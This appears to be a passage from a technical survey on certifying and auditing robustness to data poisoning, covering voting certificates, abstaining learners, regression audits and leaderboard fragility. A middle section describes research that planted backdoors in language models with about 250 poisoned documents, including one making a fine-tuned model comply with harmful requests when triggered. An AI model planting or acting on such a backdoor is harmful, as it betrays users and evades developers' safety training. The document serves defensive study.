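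Another drawback of voting is that the result may not belong to the class. The majority vote of many linear classifiers, for example, is generally not linear. For users who need a single linear rule, perhaps because it is easier to explain, Hanneke and colleagues give a learner whose error is at most proportional to ηd³ in d dimensions. They leave open whether the extra factor is necessary.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

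In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi proposed a similar limit for individual learning problems. They conjecture that if an accurate prediction requires n clean examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones.

Voting establishes one direction of the conjecture. Suppose a learner is usually right with 500 examples. A training set of 50,000 can supply 100 shards of that size, and if 90 of the 100 networks trained on them vote for the right answer and 10 for a rival, the result survives at least 39 insertions or deletions. The other direction is that no method could tolerate many times more edits. Wang, Levine and Feizi proved this for several simple learning problems but not in general.

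The theorem of Hanneke and colleagues fits the same pattern. For a class of VC dimension d, reaching an error of ε requires on the order of d/ε clean examples in the worst case. Under the conjecture, the tolerable fraction of poisoned examples would then be about ε/d, which is equivalent to an error proportional to ηd.

If the base learner needed half as many examples, voting could use twice as many shards and certify about twice the radius. Wang, Levine and Feizi tested this by changing only the data augmentation, the altered copies of training images that each network learns from. They reported about double DPA's certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and triple on the road signs, with no loss of accuracy.

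The conjecture ignores constant factors, which matter in practice. Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified single models against more label flips than DPA's rule allows. This result does not contradict the conjecture, but it shows that other methods can outperform one that is optimal up to a constant.

### Certifying that a prediction is correct

Balcan and colleagues certify correctness rather than stability, if the true rule belongs to a known class. For each of the two labels a new input could have, their learner finds the rule that best fits the training data among those that assign the input that label.

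Suppose the bank has 1,000 past loans. The best rule that approves the applicant disagrees with 4 of them, and the best rule that refuses disagrees with 60. If refusing were correct, the true rule would disagree with at least 60 of the loans, and those loans would have to be corrupt. The learner therefore returns "approve" and guarantees that this is correct if at most 59 loans, or 5.9 percent, are corrupt. If both labels fit the data equally well, it abstains.

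No learner with this kind of guarantee can be confident about more inputs than the method of Balcan and colleagues. Suppose the true rule and another rule disagree about 100 of the 1,000 past loans and also about the new applicant. An attacker who can change 50 labels can make half of the disputed loans agree with each rule. The resulting data could have come from either rule with 50 changes, so the learner cannot safely return either label. In general, a learner can guarantee its answer against a fraction η of corrupt examples only on inputs where the true rule agrees with every rule that differs from it on at most 2η of the training data. The method of Balcan and colleagues gives a guarantee on all such inputs.

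How often the learner abstains depends on the problem. For linear classifiers with data spread evenly over a ball in nine dimensions, Balcan and colleagues show that a learner with enough data can still answer confidently on more than 80 percent of inputs when 1 percent of the data is poisoned. The guarantee falls to about 34 percent of inputs in 100 dimensions, and to about 5 percent in nine dimensions if the attacker controls 5 percent of the data.

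For a large neural network, the learner might never answer, because a class flexible enough to fit any labels can fit the training data perfectly whichever label it gives the new input, so neither label fits better. The guarantee is useful only when the class is narrow, and a narrow class is less likely to contain the true rule. Balcan and colleagues extend their method to cases where no rule in the class is perfect. A confident answer can then be wrong, but only on inputs where every low-error rule in the class is wrong.

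Finding the best-fitting rule can also take too long, even for linear classifiers. Balcan and colleagues give a faster algorithm for these classifiers on some well-behaved distributions, including the normal, but it assumes a weaker attacker who cannot choose which examples to replace.

### Streams with injected examples

Abstention is penalized differently when examples arrive one at a time. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) studies a learner that must label each input or abstain before seeing the correct label. Most inputs come from a fixed distribution, but an attacker can insert others at any point. The labels are always correct, and the learner never finds out which inputs were inserted. Every wrong answer counts as an error, but an abstention counts only if the input came from the distribution.

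An earlier result showed that a learner that knows the distribution exactly can keep its total error over T rounds to the order of d² log T, where d is the VC dimension of the class. Edelman and Goel prove that a learner without this knowledge must make on the order of √T errors in the worst case, even when d = 1. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and ln T is about 14.

Their proof uses a tree in which every branching point has many branches. The correct rule labels one path from the root as positive and everything else as negative. With a million rounds, the attacker divides the stream into about 1,000 blocks of 1,000 inputs. In each block, the learner sees branches from one point on the path, and only one of that point's branches, out of about 1,000, is positive. One randomly chosen block is genuine, and the attacker injects the rest.

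In any round before the positive branch appears, answering "negative" has about a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. Abstaining has about the same chance of counting as an error, because the block might be the genuine one. The learner cannot reduce either risk, and what it learns in one block does not help in the next, so it makes at least several hundred errors on average over the whole stream.

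Under attack, some classes can be learned only if the learner may abstain. Blum and colleagues (2021) showed that an attacker who adds only correctly labelled examples can defeat any learner of linear classifiers in the plane that must always answer. Edelman and Goel give a learner for the same class that may abstain. Its total error over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(2/3), or roughly 10,000 in a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The attacker can still spoil the answer to a particular genuine input, but this may take many injected examples. If the learner answers those correctly or abstains on them, the whole attack adds only one error to the total.

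## Attacks, resampling and audits compared with the guarantees

When no certificate is available, researchers can still test a procedure by attacking its data, deleting examples at random, or searching for the few examples whose removal would overturn the result. These experiments can be run on much larger systems than the proofs can cover, but they establish different things.

A certificate of radius r shows that changing the output takes more than r edits. A successful attack with m edits shows that m are enough, so the smallest number of edits that changes the output lies between r + 1 and m, provided both bounds count the same kind of edit. In the company's evaluation, where model X won 56 questions and model Y won 44, counting certifies the choice of X against 11 deletions. Deleting 12 of X's wins produces a tie, and deleting 13 puts Y ahead by 44 to 43, so there is no gap between the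 two bounds.

A failed attack gives no bound. Suppose X leads Y by 56 wins to 44. If an attacker deletes 12 of X's wins and one of Y's, X still leads, but deleting 13 of X's wins would have put Y ahead.

### Random and worst-case edits

Deleting 13 questions at random reverses the result only if all 13 happen to be X's wins. This occurs about once in 3,800 draws.

Deleting 20 at random is not much more effective. Y comes out ahead only if at least 17 of the 20 are X's wins, and an average draw contains about 11. The probability is

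Σ C(56, x) × C(44, 20 − x) / C(100, 20), for x from 17 to 20,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This comes to 0.28 percent, or about one draw in 350. Another 1.1 percent of draws end in a tie.

A company that tried 1,000 random deletions of this size would see about three reversals. It could conclude that losing 20 questions by accident is unlikely to change the result, but someone who chose which 20 to delete could reverse it every time. Trying more random deletions of the same size would only measure the 0.28 percent more precisely. Larger random deletions don't approach the worst case either, since Y wins only 44 percent of the time even with a single question left.

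Statisticians often use the bootstrap, which draws 100 questions from the original 100 with repeats allowed. Y comes out ahead in about 10 percent of draws. That share estimates how often the choice would change if the company had used different questions of the same kind, which neither a certificate nor an attack measures.

### Poisoning language models with 250 documents

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published what they describe as the largest experiments so far on poisoning pretraining data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently.

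The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the training text. The documents planted a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. They also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. They trained each configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

They measured success by how much the model's perplexity, a standard score of how unpredictable text is, rose after the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeable gibberish. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed at every size.

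The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. If an attacker needed a fixed share of the data, as earlier studies had assumed, they would have needed more than 5,000 documents for the largest model.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that made it comply with harmful requests containing the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. They found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface.

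The study did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the safety training that developers normally do afterwards, so it does not demonstrate a complete attack on a finished product. In a separate test on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. According to Anthropic's summary, it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

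A different attack might need fewer documents, so the failure with 100 doesn't show that 100 are harmless. For triggered prompts, the study shows only that the smallest number of documents that can do damage is at most 250 for these models.

### How 250 compares with certified radii

The table sets this attack beside certificates from earlier sections. All the edits are insertions, although the certificates also cover deletions.

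| Result | Model | Data open to edits | Edits | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | One model, 0.6 to 13 billion parameters | Pretraining text | 250 | Enough to plant a simple backdoor |
| Ghitu and Wicker, tool calls | Vote of 500 models, 1 billion parameters each | 50,000 fine-tuning examples | 249 | Cannot change the chosen tool on at least half of the test prompts |
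| Ghitu and Wicker, preferences | Vote of 20 models, 1 to 4 billion parameters each | Preference comparisons | 9 | Cannot change the first token on 42 to 62 percent of prompts, with a run-off |
| Levine and Feizi, photographs | Vote of 50 small image networks | 50,000 images | 9 | Cannot change the correct answer on at least half of the test images |

249 and 250 are close only by coincidence, because Ghitu and Wicker's figure depends on how many shards they chose. Their certificate also protects a choice among known tools after fine-tuning, whereas the attack poisoned pretraining data to make a single model write gibberish.

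To certify a pretrained model against 250 insertions by voting, a developer would need about 500 shards. Splitting the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model in the study among 501 shards would leave each with about 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a network of 26 million parameters, about a fifth the size of GPT-2 Small. A vote among networks this small would be a much weaker language model than the original.

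The certificate probably understates how hard the vote is to attack. It assumes that one document can control a network, while Souly and colleagues failed to plant their backdoor with 100. If each of the 501 networks needed 250 poisoned documents, an attacker would need about 63,000 to control a majority. This illustrates how far apart the two kinds of bound can be, though the figure is only a guess, since the networks would be much smaller than any in the study and a better attack might need fewer documents.

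If the shards stay the same size, ten times as much text would also give ten times as many votes and ten times the maximum radius. In the study, by contrast, training the two smaller single models on four times as much clean text did not noticeably protect them.

### Finding the examples that matter most

Attacking the choice between X and Y is easy because each question counts once. In a regression, which fits a line or another formula to data, the effect of removing one example depends on which others remain, and trying every set of removals is again impractical.

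Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, proposed a much faster search. It gives every example a weight of 1, so that dropping an example means lowering its weight to 0. It then calculates how quickly the result of interest changes as each weight moves slightly away from 1. This rate, ψₙ for example n, is the example's influence. If φ is the original result and wₙ are the new weights, the approximate new result is

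φ + Σ (wₙ − 1) ψₙ.

The method picks the m examples with the largest positive influences, since dropping them should lower the result the most. The researcher then reruns the regression without them. If the conclusion changes, those m examples are a confirmed attack, even if the approximation that found them was rough. Otherwise, a more damaging set may still exist.

For the company's evaluation, the approximation is exact, because each of X's wins adds exactly one to its lead.

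Broderick and colleagues applied the method to well-known studies in economics. In a trial of small loans in Mexico, removing a single household out of about 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on profits. In a study of health insurance in Oregon, removing less than 1 percent of the data changed the sign of some estimated effects on health. Other results appeared to withstand the removal of 5 or even 10 percent.

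Statistical significance does not protect a result against such removals. Suppose model X beats model Y on 5,100 of 10,000 questions and loses the rest. Its lead of 200 is about two standard errors from zero, which many researchers would call significant. Yet deleting 201 of X's wins, or 2 percent of the questions, reverses the result. With a million questions, a lead of 2,000 is just as significant, and deleting 0.2 percent of the questions reverses it.

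When a few examples can overturn a result, Broderick and colleagues suggest more caution in applying it to other populations, which always differ somewhat from the one in the study. They don't recommend discarding the result for that reason.

### When the search fails

In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) looked for realistic data that would mislead this method and several others. Their simplest case has 1,000 points scattered around a falling line, plus one point a million units up and to the right. The line fitted to all 1,001 points has a slope of almost 1, but removing the distant point changes the slope to almost −1.

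The influence method does not find the distant point. That point pulls the line almost exactly through itself, so a slight change in its weight hardly moves the line. Its calculated influence is therefore close to zero, even though deleting the point reverses the slope.

One remedy is to calculate the exact effect of removing each example individually, then add up the effects for a group. This works for a single outlier but can fail for several. In another test, ten points far from the other 1,000 raised the slope from −0.99 to 0.52. When one of the ten is removed, the other nine still keep the slope high, so the individual effects understate the effect of the group, a problem statisticians call masking. Both additive methods chose a mixture of points from the two groups, and removing those points did not reverse the slope's sign.

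A greedy search did better. It removes the example with the largest exact effect, reruns the regression, recalculates the exact effects, and repeats. This version passed every test that Huang, Burt and colleagues tried.

But a greedy search can fail too. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, took a dataset whose conclusion survives the removal of any 158 examples and altered one variable slightly so that a few removals could overturn the conclusion. Neither the influence method nor the greedy search detected the weakness.

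### Audits of leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, ranks language models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. It gives each model a score θ and assumes that model i beats model j with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. A computer finds the scores that best fit all the votes and ranks the models by score. With only two models, the one with more wins ranks first, as in the company's evaluation. With many models, a vote between any two can affect the scores of all the others.

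Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) adapted the influence method to these scores in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. Removing two of the 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena changed the top-ranked model. The data are now old, since the leading models were two versions of GPT-4.

The second-ranked version had lost both votes to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such a loss lowers a model's score more than a loss to an equal, because the Bradley–Terry model assigns it a very low probability. Removing the two votes raised the second-ranked version's score just enough for it to overtake the first.

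Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, tested adding and reversing votes as well as removing them. They allowed changes to up to 5 percent of each dataset, which is 2,873 votes for Chatbot Arena and about 14 matches for a small set of tennis results. The table shows how many changes it took in each paper to replace the top-ranked model, player or team.

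| Data | Votes or matches | Removals, Huang, Shen and colleagues | Removals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Basketball (NBA) | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | About 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena (web design) | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
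| Tennis (ATP) | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

An upper bound found by search can be loose. On WebDev Arena, Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed 179 removals, while the other search needed only 18. The papers may handle ties differently, which could explain part of the gap. But Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed only 12 reversals, and reversing a vote usually has about twice the effect of removing it, so their search for removals was probably poor.

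MT-Bench was the hardest to change, requiring 2.7 percent of its votes. It uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, whereas the arenas collect prompts and votes from the public. It also compares only six models. The result may simply reflect a wider gap between its top two models, because both papers' methods reverse models more easily when their scores are similar.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also calculated an overall stability score, the average of separate scores for the top position, the confidence intervals and the whole ranking. MT-Bench scored highest, at 0.662, while tennis and WebDev Arena scored lowest, at 0.452 and 0.455. The average can hide a fragile top position. Chatbot Arena scored 0.656, almost the same as MT-Bench, even though reversing three votes could change its leader.

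Tennis was the most stable dataset for the top position alone, because the score depends on the share of the data that must change. Three reversals are about 1 percent of 278 matches but only about 0.005 percent of 57,477 votes. The counts are more useful for judging how many fake votes an attacker would need.

Random changes did much less damage than chosen ones. On Chatbot Arena, 30 chosen reversals swapped the order of about 15 of the 2,016 possible pairs of models, while 30 random ones hardly changed the ranking.

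Many of these changes swap models that were almost tied, so Oyarhoseini and colleagues also required the new leader of a pair to be ahead by more than the uncertainty in both scores. This took 13 times as many changes on average. At one position in the Chatbot Arena ranking, for example, the number of removals rose from 2 to 19, which is still a very small share of the votes.

Neither paper proves a lower bound. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues call a ranking "robust" to added votes, they mean their search found no damaging set within the 5 percent budget. Huang, Shen and colleagues warn that their method can miss damaging sets.

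### Certified audits of regressions

Lower bounds also exist for ordinary linear regression. *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions* (Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) defines a result's stability as the smallest amount of data whose removal brings a chosen coefficient to zero. The definition allows removing fractions of an example. This gives an attacker more freedom, so a lower bound on the fractional amount is also a lower bound on the number of whole examples.

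Their approach becomes impractical as the number of variables P grows. In one version, the number of optimisation problems to solve grows roughly as P^(P/2), which is on the order of 200 billion for 18 variables.

*Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023) presents faster algorithms for common study designs, such as those with a single yes-or-no treatment. But according to Rubinstein and Hopkins, no earlier method gave a useful lower bound in practice for data with four or more dimensions.

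Rubinstein and Hopkins start from the same influences as Broderick and colleagues, but also limit the error in the approximation. For linear regression, the exact effect of removing a set of examples is the sum of their influences plus a correction. The largest sum for k examples is easy to find by sorting. The correction depends on how the removed examples interact, and its size is at most

(A × B) / (1 − C).

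A, B and C are each an upper limit on the length of the sum of any k vectors calculated from the data. The method finds these limits quickly by sorting, but they may be higher than the true maximum lengths. If the largest sum of influences plus the largest correction is smaller than the coefficient, removing k examples cannot change the coefficient's sign.

The formula fails when C reaches 1, which can happen if removing k examples could eliminate all the variation in some variable. This is common in economics, where a regression may have a separate yes-or-no variable for every country. A second version of the method, OHARE, avoids this by first subtracting each country's average and then tracking how removals change those averages.

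Rubinstein and Hopkins tested OHARE on 14 regressions from three published studies. For five of them, the table shows the range that contains the smallest number of removals needed to reverse the sign.

| Regression | Examples | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers, smallest range | 4,543 | 5 | 5 |
| Cash transfers, largest range | 10,368 | 178 | 555 |
| Accuracy of governments' growth figures | 3,895 | 29 | 110 |
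| Oregon health insurance, general health | 23,361 | 77 | 257 |
| Oregon health insurance, days in good health | 21,881 | 21 | 72 |

In the first row, the exact minimum number of removals that reverses the sign is five. Exact solvers can also find such a minimum for very small trained models, but OHARE took six seconds on a dataset with thousands of points.

The third row comes from a study of whether democracies publish more accurate growth figures than dictatorships. Removing a particular set of 110 examples, or 2.8 percent of the data, reverses the study's conclusion, while removing any 28 or fewer cannot. Nobody knows whether removing between 29 and 109 could reverse it. That range could narrow if a better search found a smaller set that works or a better proof ruled out sets larger than 28.

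These certificates need no assumptions about where the data came from. They cover only removals, so they do not protect the conclusion against 28 wrong entries. Rubinstein and Hopkins leave other kinds of edits to future work, along with logistic regression, which includes the Bradley–Terry model. Progress there might make it possible to certify leaderboards.

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* also gives both bounds, for label changes in linear classifiers. It splits the training data into pieces and, for each piece, finds the smallest number of training labels that a linear classifier must contradict to give the test input the attacker's label. One classifier has to fit all the pieces, so adding up these numbers gives a lower bound. The definition assumes that the classifier fits the altered labels perfectly, so a learner that tolerates some training errors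 might change its prediction after fewer label changes.

### Threats that each method can miss

The main argument for attacks is that they test systems as people build them. Souly and colleagues could attack GPT-3.5-turbo through a public interface, without access to its weights or training code. Huang, Shen and colleagues can check a leaderboard with 50,000 votes in under three minutes on a personal computer, and their method identifies the votes responsible so that the people running the leaderboard can inspect them.

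An attack can also reveal a mistake in a proof. If four removals had reversed the cash-transfer result, the lower bound of five would have been wrong.

An attack tests only the strategies its designers thought of. In Ghitu and Wicker's backdoor experiment, for example, an attacker who knew the shard assignments could have targeted the shards that were easiest to change.

A certificate covers every attacker within its rules, but real threats may fall outside those rules. For example, if LMArena withdraws a model and deletes all its votes, the edit may be far larger than any reasonable budget. Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena data, which deleted 6.2 percent of the votes, changed the positions of 28 other models and replaced five of the top ten.

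The certificate for tool calls has a more serious gap because it does not cover the pretraining text used for all 500 networks. If a backdoor planted in that text survived fine-tuning, the networks could vote together for the attacker's choice, and the certificate would still be true.
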